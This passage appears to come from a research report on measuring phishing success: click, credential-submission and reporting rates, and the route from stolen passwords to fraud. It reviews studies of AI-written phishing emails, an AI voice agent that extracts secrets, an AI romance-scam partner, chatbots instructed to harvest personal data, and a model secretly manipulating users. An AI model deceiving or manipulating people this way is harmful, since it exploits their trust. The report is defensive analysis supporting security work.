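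Averaging over easy and hard emails may also have hidden a difference in the effect of training. The estimated effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis treat their test for this pattern as negative, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. They also point out that the same company made the training and the test emails, so trained employees may have learned to recognise that company's style. I would report results separately for each level of difficulty because of this pattern, but I would not yet treat it as evidence that training works on hard emails.

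The Phish Scale is less useful for AI phishing experiments because adjusting click rates for difficulty would remove much of the effect researchers want to measure. An AI that removes spelling mistakes and fits the story to the recipient's job makes the email harder to recognise as phishing. Researchers would do better to use many lures, have both the AI and the human write a version of each, and compare the versions.

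### When a click is enough

Clicks remain the usual measure for some good reasons. Standard software records them automatically, and they reflect what people do at work rather than what they say they would do. Researchers can count them without asking for a password.

Clicks are also common enough to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 10% to 5%, a study needs about 430 people in each group. For a rarer outcome that falls from 2% to 1%, the study needs about 2,300 in each group. A small organisation may have too few people to detect a change in the rarer outcome, even if that outcome is closer to what it cares about.

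In a drive-by download, the linked page tries to install malicious software as soon as it loads, so someone who was suspicious but clicked out of curiosity is in as much danger as someone who believed the email. Even a low click rate leaves a risk, because a single infected computer can be enough to let an attacker in. The Outlook email, the least successful in the hospital trial, still drew about 90 clicks from 4,931 recipients.

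If the attacker wants people to type a password into a linked page, the click rate is only an upper limit on how many could do so. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have differed if they had measured whether people entered credentials. Heiding and colleagues didn't measure this either, so they used a figure from marketing to estimate how often a click would earn an attacker money. They list what happens after the click as a subject for future research.

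## Entering credentials and other risky compliance

The submission rate measures a step closer to harm than the click rate does, because it counts people who typed something into the linked page. But responsible testers don't keep what people typed, so the count may include people who entered fake credentials.

### What the server keeps

The link in a credential test leads to an imitation login page. When someone submits the form, the tester's server logs that this recipient entered data and discards the data. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* did not store the passwords its employees typed or check whether they were correct.

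Testers therefore can't tell from the log whether an employee typed a working password, an expired or incomplete one, or unrelated text. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that their count may be too high for this reason. A tester could compare each entry with the real password and record only whether they match, but the test page would then be handling working passwords, a danger the usual design avoids.

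Some people who enter made-up credentials may be protesting the test. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, raises the possibility that people who dislike phishing tests fail them on purpose. It still counts entering credentials, rather than clicking, as a failure, because people often open a site to check whether it is legitimate.

The rate can also be too low. If the imitation login page is cruder than one a criminal would build, some people who believed the email will stop when they see it.

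### Fifteen months of clicks and dangerous actions

In Lain and colleagues' study, 14,733 employees each received eight emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Five linked to a website and three carried an attachment. The company recorded clicks and, separately, "dangerous actions", which meant falling for the website (by entering credentials, for example) or enabling macros in the attachment.

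| | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,864 emails | 6,680 (5.67%) | 4,885 (4.14%) |
| Employees with at least one | 4,729 (32.1%) | 3,747 (25.4%) |
| Group with no training page | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Group with a training page | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| Group with no email warnings | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Group with short warnings | 1,427 | 998 |
| Group with detailed warnings | 1,289 | 893 |

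Dividing the dangerous actions by the clicks gives a conversion rate of 73%. This overstates the rate for login pages, because the researchers set clicks equal to dangerous actions for the attachment emails, giving those emails a conversion rate of 100%. All 1,795 clicks that went no further must therefore have come from the five emails with links. If the three attachment emails produced three-eighths of the dangerous actions, the conversion rate for links was about 63%. If they produced half, it was about 58%. The paper charts the dangerous actions for each email but not the clicks, so readers can't calculate each email's conversion rate.

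The study's best-known finding, that training backfired, holds for both clicks and dangerous actions, but the effect is larger for dangerous actions. The two training groups were almost the same size, and the group with the training page made 16% more clicks and 27% more dangerous actions. It had slightly fewer clicks that stopped short of a dangerous action (863 against 932), so all of its excess clicks were ones that led to a dangerous action.

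Invented passwords are unlikely to explain why the trained group took more dangerous actions. The difference would disappear only if at least 21% of that group's dangerous actions were bogus and none of the other group's were. A false sense of security is a more plausible reason. Among survey respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe. Someone who expects the company to catch attacks has less reason to stop at a login page. But the survey drew only 151 complete responses, and the result applies to training that employees saw only after a dangerous action and could skip.

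Email warnings were effective whether measured by clicks or by dangerous actions. The short warning cut clicks by 64% and dangerous actions by 67%, and the detailed one cut clicks by 67% and dangerous actions by 70%.

Counting the people who failed at least once, instead of the failures, can be misleading. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 30.2% of the employees assigned to immediate training alone entered data at least once, compared with 24.9% of the control group. Employees saw the training only after their first failure, so it can't have caused that failure, and the higher rate isn't another case of harmful training. Afterwards, the employees who had received training improved relative to the control group.

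### How conversion varies with the lure

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* gives both clicks and entries for three lures, each of which went to about 3,000 university employees. A communications professional wrote one version of each email and GPT-4 wrote the other. Combining the two versions gives these rates:

| Lure | Click rate | Clickers who entered data | Submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
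| A supervisor asks for professional development details | 21.5% | 50% (329 of 652) | 10.9% |
| Staff can reserve glasses for a solar eclipse | 8.4% | 39% (102 of 259) | 3.3% |
| An unfamiliar colleague offers a remote job | 4.7% | 23% (32 of 141) | 1.1% |

The supervisor email drew between four and five times as many clicks as the job offer but ten times as many credential submissions. Applying the average conversion rate of 44% to the job offer's click rate gives a predicted submission rate of about 2%, nearly double the actual rate.

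These rates apply to an attacker who has already taken over an account inside the university. The emails came from internal addresses and bypassed the filters. Some of the people who entered data said they had trusted the link because its domain was connected with the university. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and their average agreement that the internal address had influenced them was 4.77 out of 5. An outside attacker using the same text would probably collect fewer passwords.

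GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 12.2%, against 10.9% for the human writer's, and a submission rate of 5.4% against 4.8%. GPT-4's relative advantage was almost the same on both measures, at 11% for clicks and 13% for submissions, but the paper marks only the click difference as statistically significant. Submissions were rarer, so chance could more easily explain the difference. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that AI obtains no more passwords than a human writer. Even the click result is borderline, since its t-value of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-sided test.

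The conversion rate soon becomes meaningless as groups get smaller. Among recipients who supervised other staff, the human-written job offer drew two clicks and one entry, a conversion rate of 50%, while GPT-4's drew one click and no entries, a rate of 0%.

Raw counts of entries are no easier to interpret. Caltech's *Phishing Alert Think Before You Click* reported to staff and students that more than 1,000 people had entered credentials in its latest test, up 260% from the previous one. That is 3.6 times as many, but changing the lure made a tenfold difference at the other university. Without the number of recipients and the difficulty of both lures, nobody can tell whether people at Caltech had become more careless.

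### Yahoo's case against the click rate

The security team at Yahoo (then called Verizon Media) stopped using the click rate. Yahoo's *Phishing Test Click-Rate Metrics* (2021) argues that training people not to click is futile because they have hundreds of chances to click a link every day, and that being permanently on guard is bad for their health. The most common attacks the team saw tried to capture passwords or change payment details, which takes more than a click.

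The team's tests all lead to an imitation of the company's login page, and the team tries to attract as many clicks as possible because a real attacker would. It leaves the label that marks outside email in place but doesn't add spelling mistakes as clues. It calculates two main rates from the number of credential entries. The "credential capture rate" is that number divided by the number of people who reached the fake page. The "susceptibility rate" is the same number divided by the number of emails sent, which matches this report's definition of the submission rate.

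A stronger lure draws more clicks, which lets the team measure more precisely what its staff do at a login page. If 1,000 people get an email and 5% click, only 50 see the login page. A capture rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If 30% click, the margin shrinks to about 6 points.

However, the capture rate can fall even when a lure collects more passwords, which matters more for a team trying to increase clicks. Suppose 100 people click and 50 of them enter a password. A more amusing lure attracts 200 extra people, of whom 20 enter a password. The capture rate falls from 50% to 23%, but the attacker has gained 20 more passwords. The submission rate would show the increase, so studies should report both rates together.

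Yahoo's own evidence of success has this problem. *Building a Security Propaganda Machine* (Pearlson, Sposito and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rate at which tests captured employees' credentials halved after Yahoo changed its approach. Members of the security team co-wrote the paper, and the figure compares the company with its own past. At the university in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, switching from the supervisor email to the job offer would have more than halved the capture rate with no change in the staff. The fall at Yahoo could still be real. Use of the company's password manager tripled, and such a program normally won't fill in a saved password on an unfamiliar site. This protection would lower the submission rate but not the click rate, because the employee still clicks.

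Yahoo concedes that some attacks still need only a click, but calls them increasingly rare and limits its argument to organisations that keep their devices' software up to date. A rough calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose that 1,000 emails produce 100 clicks and 40 submitted passwords, and half of those passwords open an account, giving the attacker 20 accounts. An attack that needs only a click would have to work on one in five of the clickers' devices to compromise 20 devices. On a well-maintained network, it might work on one in a hundred, infecting a single device.

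A single infected computer can still be enough. Organisations that install updates slowly, or whose staff read work email on their own phones, have less reason to ignore clicks. The claim that one-click attacks are rare dates from 2021, so a security team should check it against the attacks it faces now.

Yahoo's broader advice survives these objections. It suggests that organisations count whichever act would make the attack succeed, such as replying with particular information or downloading a program. By that rule, a team worried about one-click attacks should count clicks. A team worried about stolen passwords should count entries, while remembering that some of the people who left the login page may just have lost interest. (Yahoo calls them "superheroes".)

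### Secrets told to a voice agent

Some AI experiments have measured riskier acts than a click by using a conversation instead of an email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, a GPT-4-based program that phones people and tries to extract secrets (vishing is phishing by voice). The 240 participants were paid to play a secretary at an invented company. Each received made-up information about the company, some public and some secret, and then took three calls. In one call, ViKing tried to obtain one secret, either the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's social security number.

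The secret was disclosed by 124 people (52%). The researchers had invented the secrets, so they could check whether the answers were true, which isn't possible with an ordinary simulated login page. Three people deliberately gave false information. The paper's breakdown of failed calls implies that, in groups of 80 people each, 61% disclosed the phone number, 50% the social security number and 44% the login details.

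The instructions participants received mattered even more. Of those told only to behave professionally, 77% disclosed the secret, compared with 33% of a later group told that the company had already suffered attacks by phone. The average disclosure rate of 52% therefore depends as much on the mix of instructions as on the AI.

Several features of the design probably raised these rates. The participants had no secrets of their own at stake, and their role was to help callers. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let an answering machine take a call, though a real attacker would count them as failures. However, ViKing often interrupted people while they were spelling out a password, and those calls were less likely to succeed, so a smoother voice system might have obtained more. The study had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would.

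After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 52% disclosed the secret, at least a third must have both recognised the AI and told it the secret, if their recollections were accurate. Recognising a synthetic voice is therefore a poor proxy for refusing the caller's request. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people the opening segments of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. The clips contained no requests, so the study can test recognition but not compliance.

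### An app installed for a new friend

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks building an emotional bond and then persuades the victim to invest through a fraudulent platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building part in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For seven days, 22 participants texted with two partners. They didn't know that one was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other a member of university staff trained for the study. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the investment platform.

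The AI got 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (about four). Each participant dealt with both an AI and a human partner, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. An exact McNemar test, which compares those who complied with only one partner, gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The paper calls the difference significant but doesn't report how many people installed both apps.

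The requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app and gave a different reason for it. Some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners had only six hours of training and did the work as part of their normal jobs, and Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced scammers would probably have done better. Both partners would have to ask for the same app, or swap apps halfway through the sample, to isolate the effect of the AI.

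As Gressel and colleagues say, the two percentages reflect trust and do not predict financial loss. The participants had joined a university study and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting to each partner, so installing an app may have felt like a safe part of the study. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study. Counting them as refusals would reduce the rates to about 31% and 13%. But the rates could be too low for some real targets, because the participants were well educated and scammers often have months to work on a victim.

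### True and invented personal details

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) provides the best check on invented answers. It randomly assigned people to one of several chatbots, some instructed to collect personal information and others ordinary assistants, and analysed 502 participants. More than 90% of the people who used a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who got a voluntary web form. People also disclosed far less to the ordinary assistants, but those assistants rarely asked for anything.

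The study counted the personal details in each conversation, most often harmless ones such as age, hobbies and country. Chatbots that asked openly for information collected the most details, whether or not they had instructions to help the user first. A chatbot that responded with sympathy and stories of its own collected fewer.

The participants had already given some of the same details to the recruitment platform, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers. They sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and could check the answers of 41. The records confirmed a false answer for 40 of those 41. The researchers could also check the answers of 20 people who said they had been truthful, and three of them had given details that didn't match.

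Of the 40 participants confirmed to have given false answers, 33 had used one of the two kinds of chatbot that asked openly for personal details, four had used the sympathetic one and three an ordinary assistant. The chatbots that asked openly also collected the most details, but the totals include false answers, so they don't show which chatbot collected the most accurate information about its users.

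## Reporting a suspicious message

Clicks and submissions show whether individual people resisted a message, while reports show whether the organisation found out about it. One report can alert a security team to an attack on thousands of people, but the team learns nothing if a thousand people recognise the message and delete it without reporting it. People can report a message whether or not they clicked, so the click rate doesn't determine the reporting rate.

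Sophos, a security company, treats the number of reports as the main result of its own phishing exercises. McKerchar explains in *Phake phishing* that early in a real attack, the security team doesn't know how many people have clicked, and may not know about the attack until someone reports the email. The team can then look for employees who have already visited the attacker's website. Sophos has a commercial interest in this view because it offers customers a reporting button, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

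*Phishing attacks*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a real case in which a financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malicious software. A filter stopped 1,750 of them. Employees clicked on 14 of the remaining 50 and reported 25, including some they had already clicked on. Those reports were the first sign that the attack had got past the filter.

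The click rate for delivered emails was therefore 28% and the reporting rate 50%, but neither figure measures how much the reports helped. Thirteen of the 14 clicks did no damage because the devices were up to date. On the other device, the company detected the malware's attempt to contact its operator. The reports may have led the company to clean that device sooner, but NCSC's account doesn't give the timings needed to check this.

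### Employees as a detection system

*Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month study at a company by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, provides the best evidence on group detection. The company added a reporting button to the email program of all participants and another 6,300 employees. An automatic tool examined each reported email more thoroughly than the ordinary filter could, and IT staff could confirm or override its classification.

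Participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated phishing emails, or 9.4%. Employees who frequently used computers in their jobs reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 7.6% for shop staff and others who mostly used one specialised program.

About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Only about 1% of recipients reported an email within the first five minutes.

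Lain and colleagues apply these figures to an imaginary attack on 100 employees. They predict 8 to 25 reports, with one arriving in the first five minutes "with high probability", but their data support a weaker claim. Their eight emails each drew between 832 and 2,538 reports, or 6 to 17 per 100 recipients. At the average rate of 9.4%, the chance that at least one of the 100 employees reports the email within five minutes is about 61%, rising to about 94% within half an hour. With 1,000 recipients, a report within five minutes is almost certain.

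These are estimates, because the company sent its test emails at random times over many months. In a real mass attack, people in the same office would get the email at the same time. They might discuss it and report it sooner, or each might assume that someone else had already reported it.

The study's figure for accuracy needs more care. The paper puts the average accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. The published totals reproduce the 68% almost exactly if the simulated emails are included, and every report of a simulated email is correct by definition. The picture for ordinary mail is much worse:

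| Reported emails that were not part of the exercise | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3,531 | 49% |
| Spam or unwanted newsletters | 2,371 | 33% |
| The rest, including real phishing | 1,289 | 18% |
| Total | 7,191 | 100% |

This low accuracy did little harm, because the automatic tool handled most of the reports. IT staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the tool in 50 of them. Without the tool, they would have had to examine about 16 reports a day. A small organisation that can't afford such a tool may find the same reporting rate much harder to handle.

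Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for the whole 15 months. Only 29% of participants reported anything, and 90% of all employees who reported sent six reports or fewer. That was enough to keep warnings coming in, though it would be a poor result if the aim were for everyone to report.

Employees also reported real attacks, sending 918 reports of genuine phishing emails in the last five months. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns containing 28,830 emails, about 31 for every report. They don't estimate how much damage the company could have prevented by acting on this information. The search relied on the emails in a campaign resembling one another, which is less likely if an AI system writes a different email for each person. Security teams might then have to match the links instead, since McKerchar observes that even unique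 phishing emails usually share websites and servers.

### A low rate among many people

A click or submission rate that sounds reassuring for one person can be alarming for an organisation. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *p* of entering a password, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a submission rate of 1%, the chance that at least one recipient submits a password is 63% for 100 recipients and above 99.9% for 1,000. Halving the rate to 0.5% cuts the expected number of stolen passwords among 1,000 recipients from ten to five, but the chance of at least one is still 99.3%, so an attacker who needs only one password is almost as likely to succeed.

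For a given average submission rate, the formula overstates the chance of at least one submission when people's responses are linked. For example, if a lure makes sense only to the accounts department, several people there may fall for it or nobody may.

Recent click rates are low enough for this calculation to matter. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median click rate of 1.4% for email simulations, based on 8,395 campaigns. The median for simulations using phone calls and text messages was 40% higher, at close to 2%, but was based on only 35 campaigns. At 1.4%, an attacker who reaches 50 people has about an even chance of at least one click.

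The report's section on social engineering doesn't give a reporting rate to compare with these figures. According to DomainTools, the 2025 edition gave a rate of about 21% among people with recent training, against a base rate of 5%. Part of that gap may come from differences between people who had trained recently and those who hadn't. Recent training may also have reminded people that a reporting button existed.

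### The race between report and compromise

The same multiplication helps the defenders, because they may need only one report. What matters then is whether it comes soon enough.

Suppose 5% of recipients report an email and 2% submit a password, people act independently, and reports and submissions follow the same timing. Among 100 recipients, about five will report the email and two will submit a password. Each of these seven events is equally likely to happen first, so a report comes before the first submission 5 times in 7, or 71% of the time. The rates in *Phishing in Organizations*, 9.4% for reports and 4.1% for dangerous actions, give a similar result, about 70%.

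But a report doesn't stop anyone from submitting a password until the security team has read it, decided that the threat is real and acted. For the defenders to act before the first submission, a report must come first and no submission can arrive during the delay. If submissions arrive at a steady rate of *s* per minute and the delay is *d* minutes, the chance is:

5/7 × e^(−s × d)

The table below assumes that 1% of all reports and submissions arrive each minute, which is roughly the rate of reporting between the fifth and thirtieth minutes in Lain and colleagues' study.

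| Delay before the team acts | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 0.2% |
| 60 minutes | 22% | Below 0.1% |

In a large organisation, the team almost never acts before the first submission, because 1,000 recipients produce one every five minutes. But reporting can prevent a larger share of submissions there than in a small organisation, because the first report arrives sooner. With 1,000 recipients, it arrives after about two minutes on average. If the team takes another 30 minutes to act, roughly 6 of the 20 expected submissions have happened by then, and it prevents the other 14. With 100 recipients, the first report takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so the same team acts after 50 minutes and prevents only one of the two expected submissions.

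An organisation that wants to know whether its reporting works should therefore record when each report and submission was made and how long its security team took to respond. It can then count how many submissions came too late to succeed. In the example with 1,000 recipients, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 would prevent about four more submissions from succeeding, even if the reporting rate stayed the same.

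The assumption of equal timing may make the defenders look more effective than they are. Someone who believes an urgent message may act on it at once, while someone who doubts it may not report it until later. But a late report can still help if the team resets a stolen password before the attacker uses it.

### How reporting rates can mislead

An organisation can raise its reporting rate without getting better at detecting attacks. Before it has a reporting button, some employees will phone the IT department or warn their colleagues in a group chat, and the exercise may not count these warnings. A one-click button makes reports easier both to send and to count, so comparing the rate before and after the button is introduced can't separate the two effects. Informal warnings may also continue afterwards. NCSC encourages organisations to make it easy for staff to "ask out loud" about a suspicious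 message, which could protect colleagues without adding to the number of reports.

In the study by Lain and colleagues, a randomly assigned half of the participants always heard whether an email they had reported was malicious, while the other half heard back only if it was harmless. The researchers conclude that positive feedback encouraged people to report more. But before comparing the groups, they moved people in the first group who had reported only harmless emails into the second. Most employees who reported only harmless emails had sent just one report, so moving them probably lowered the second group's average and exaggerated the benefit of positive feedback.

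Praise for reporting test emails may also teach people to look for tests. Sophos presents its exercises to staff as a game that reminds them to press the button. This could build a useful habit, but in such a game people may report test emails at a higher rate than real attacks.

The reporting rate doesn't account for false alarms, so a department that reported every email would have a perfect rate. For example, two departments might each have 1,000 people who receive 50 ordinary emails a day. The first reports 20% of simulated phishing emails and one in every 1,000 ordinary emails, while the second reports 25% and one in every 50. The second has the better reporting rate, but it sends the security team 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 50, and a real attack could easily go unnoticed among them. Organisations should therefore publish the share of reported emails that turned out to be malicious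 alongside the reporting rate, and leave test emails out of that share.

Employees who report a message are sometimes wrong about what they did with it. The button in *Phishing in Organizations* let people tick a box to say they had opened the link or attachment. In 13% of the reports of simulated emails, they ticked the box but had opened neither. A security team would rather have this error than have people leave the box blank after opening something, but it can't use the box to count clicks.

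Reports from people who fall for a message are especially valuable because the team can learn from them which account or device needs attention. In the same study, only 6% of those who performed a dangerous action reported the email immediately afterwards. The researchers calculated this figure from participants who saw no training page, since the page would have told them the email was a test.

At least 85% of the simulated emails in the study drew neither a click nor a report, and at least 39% of participants never clicked on one or reported any email in 15 months. Some of these people presumably recognised the emails and deleted them. Others may have believed them but been too busy to respond, or may never have seen them. These cases reflect very different levels of skill, but none of them alerts the security team.

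NCSC warns that people who fear punishment won't report their mistakes promptly, if at all, and that an organisation that seems to value an absence of reports gives its staff a reason to hide problems. If reports fall after a company starts disciplining people who click, staff could therefore be hiding mistakes, even if the click rate falls too. NCSC recommends counting the people who reported a phishing email as well as those who clicked.

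Reporting rates depend on the lure, as click rates do. The most reported email in Lain and colleagues' study drew three times as many reports as the least reported one. An NCSC researcher quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* warns that organisations can get any result they want by changing the test emails.

### Noticing manipulation by an AI

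A person talking with an AI system might notice that it is pushing them towards something, challenge it, or flag the conversation to someone else. Only flagging resembles a phishing report, because noticing and challenging can't protect anyone else. A study that asks participants afterwards whether the AI seemed manipulative measures noticing.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested software that points out manipulation to the user. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them used DISARM, an interface that identifies and explains manipulative tactics in the model's replies and names the hidden incentives those tactics may serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people without the interface, and they rated the advice as more biased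 and the model as less reliable.

The experiment is closer to a test of warnings on suspicious emails than to a test of reporting. It shows that people resist more when the interface flags manipulation, but not how often they would have spotted it themselves. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, the researchers found that the model was often obvious enough for participants to recognise its intent unaided. The researchers therefore made it subtler for the main experiment. The rate at which people notice manipulation would depend on how subtle the model is, just as a click rate depends on the lure.

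Smith and colleagues also analysed 1,927 messages that participants wrote to the model and identified 16 strategies for responding to it or pushing back. Counting such messages is a reasonable way to measure challenges, and a study could also record how early the first one comes. But people who challenge the model may still do what it wants. Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that people can recognise manipulation without changing their behaviour, and many participants in the ViKing phone experiment said they had recognised the AI but gave it the secret anyway. Some people will also politely ignore bad advice, so a study can't assume that everyone who didn't challenge the model was persuaded.

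The DISARM experiment could not measure false alarms because every participant talked to a manipulative model. A participant who came to distrust everything the model wrote would look perfectly protected. Smith and colleagues recognise that such warnings could cause this indiscriminate distrust. To measure it, researchers would need to give other participants an honest model and record how often they challenged or rejected its advice.

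The same problem would affect a system that collected flags from users. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and users flag 10% of those and 1% of the honest ones, the company running the model would receive 10 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about 9% of the flags would be correct. The company could still learn something if many of the correct flags described the same hidden aim, because a single instruction to the model can shape thousands of private conversations.

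## From stolen credentials to financial loss

A security team that learns of a stolen password may still have time to prevent a loss. Even if the password works and the thief gets past any second login check, the account must give access to something valuable, and the thief must move the money somewhere the bank can't recover it. Evidence on these last steps has to come from real crime.

### Why passwords may not be the scarce input

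A stolen bank password is harder to turn into money than it may seem. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, a US rule that guarantees consumers get their money back when someone steals their bank password. A thief who transfers $5,000 out of a victim's account gains little if the bank can reverse the transfer once the victim disputes it.

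Because banks can reverse transfers from a victim's account, thieves recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often without knowing that they are helping a criminal. Suppose a thief transfers $5,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who sends most of it to the thief by an irreversible method. When the bank takes back the $5,000, the mule is left with the debt. Florêncio and Herley conclude in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the thief ends up with the mule's money, not the victim's or the bank's, and that recruiting mules is the real bottleneck.

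If gangs have more stolen passwords than money mules to move the funds, losses may not rise with the submission rate. Suppose a gang has 1,000 working bank passwords but only enough mules for 20 transfers. If a better lure doubled the number of passwords, the gang could still empty only 20 accounts. Recruiting twice as many mules would double the losses without changing any rate that a phishing test records.

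*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which are liable for such losses. This is a good objection to the claim about whose money the thief gets. It is weaker against the claim that moving the money is the bottleneck, because a thief who steals from a business also has to move the money before the bank can stop it.

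A bigger problem is that many scams now need neither a password nor a mule. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported in 2025. A victim who sends cryptocurrency to a fake investment platform makes the payment personally, and it is very hard to reverse. In that kind of scam, the main limit on the scammer may be the ability to persuade victims.

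Banks can still recover some transfers if they act quickly. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Someone had reported each of these cases with enough detail to trace the money, so the percentage for all fraud is probably much lower.

### When fewer replies bring in more money

A high response rate can be bad for a scammer. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley treats people who respond but never pay as false positives. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that dealing with these people is the operation's largest cost. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start, so the few people who still reply are more likely to pay.

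Here is an invented example in which each victim pays $2,000:

| | Believable story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 5 |
| Revenue | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $30 to handle | −$10,000 | $8,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $19,000 | $9,950 |

In a study that counted replies, the believable story would look 20 times as effective, but it loses money if each reply costs the scammer $30 to pursue. At $1 per reply, it becomes the better choice. AI could lower the cost in this way by taking over the conversations, and the FBI reports that investment scammers already use it to generate thousands of them quickly. Scammers could then afford to pursue people who used to be too sceptical to be worth the effort. An experiment that compares only the response rates of AI and human messages would miss this effect.

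Herley's argument describes what a profit-seeking scammer should do, which may differ from what real scammers do.

### From phishing pages to fraudulent transactions

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide much more direct evidence in *Sunrise to Sunset*. They followed visitors to real phishing sites that imitated a major financial services company. The paper doesn't name the company, though three of the researchers worked at PayPal.

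The method works because many phishing pages load images or other files from the servers of the company they imitate, and some send visitors to the real site after taking their details. Either way, the company's server receives a request that shows which phishing page it came from. If the visitor has used the real site before, the request may also include an identifier, such as a cookie, that the company can match to a customer account. The company then checked whether the matched accounts later had fraudulent transactions.

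The data cover 404,628 phishing addresses over a year from October 2018. After removing false matches, the researchers had 19.4 million requests. About 4.8 million came from "known visitors", whom the company could match to an account, 3.8 million from automated crawlers and 10.8 million from everyone else. The paper's table shows that the 4.8 million are requests, although the abstract calls them victims. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people must be much smaller, and the researchers don't disclose it.

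Among distinct known visitors, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The transaction came 5.19 days after the visit on average, although the earliest took less than an hour. This delay gives defenders a chance to stop the fraud, even though customers were slow to report the phishing emails. The first report arrived 9.6 hours into a campaign on average, days before the typical fraud.

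Oest and colleagues describe the figure as "at least" 7.42% because they couldn't tell what happened to the unidentified visitors. That is a good reason to think there were more victims, but it doesn't show that the rate was higher, because many of the unidentified visitors may have had no account with the company. If no unidentified visitors suffered fraud there, and they made as many requests per person as the known visitors, the rate among all human visitors would be only 2.3%.

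The 7.42% figure is probably a lower bound because the company could see only its own transactions, so it would have missed fraud committed elsewhere with the same password or personal details. The company also secured tens of thousands of accounts that the project had identified, which probably prevented some fraud.

The rate could also overstate how much fraud phishing caused. The researchers inferred that customers had entered their passwords from the fraud that followed, without observing it directly. Some of these customers might have suffered fraud anyway, for example because another website had leaked their password. About 96% of the fraudulent transactions happened within 14 days of the visit, so phishing probably caused most of them. Comparing these customers with similar ones who visited no phishing page would give a better estimate.

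The figure may not apply to an ordinary phishing site. The method could detect only about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that targeted the company. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the known visitors' traffic, so the result mostly reflects a few unusually successful campaigns. The paper also doesn't report how much money the thieves took or how much the company recovered.

### Estimating the profit from AI phishing

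Heiding and colleagues built a model to estimate what the clicks in their experiment would be worth to a criminal:

revenue per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate

profit per hour = emails per hour × (revenue per email − cost per email) − hourly wage

The payoff is $136, an industry estimate of what a successful phishing attack earns. For fully automated emails, the click rate is 53.8%, and each email costs five cents and takes a person one minute. The wage is $34.55 an hour, the American average, and represents what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job. A profit of zero therefore means phishing pays as well as that job.

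At a conversion rate of 2.35%, each email earns $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, so sixty emails earn about $103. Subtracting $3 for the emails and $34.55 for the hour leaves the phisher a profit of about $66.

The conversion rate is the weakest part of the model. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns money, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing. These range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35% across industries. They describe customers who wanted to buy something, and could be too high or too low for phishing. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. If the same share applied here, the low, median and high marketing rates would imply that about 1%, 5% and 18% of submissions earn the attacker money.

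The click rate is uncertain too, because it comes from 26 volunteers who expected targeted emails. The table below shows what happens if it falls to 10%, the rate for personalised AI emails in the much larger university study by Czybik and colleagues. Heiding and colleagues did not make the calculation for 10%.

| Conversion rate | Profit per hour at 53.8% clicks | Profit per hour at 10% clicks |
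|---|---|---|
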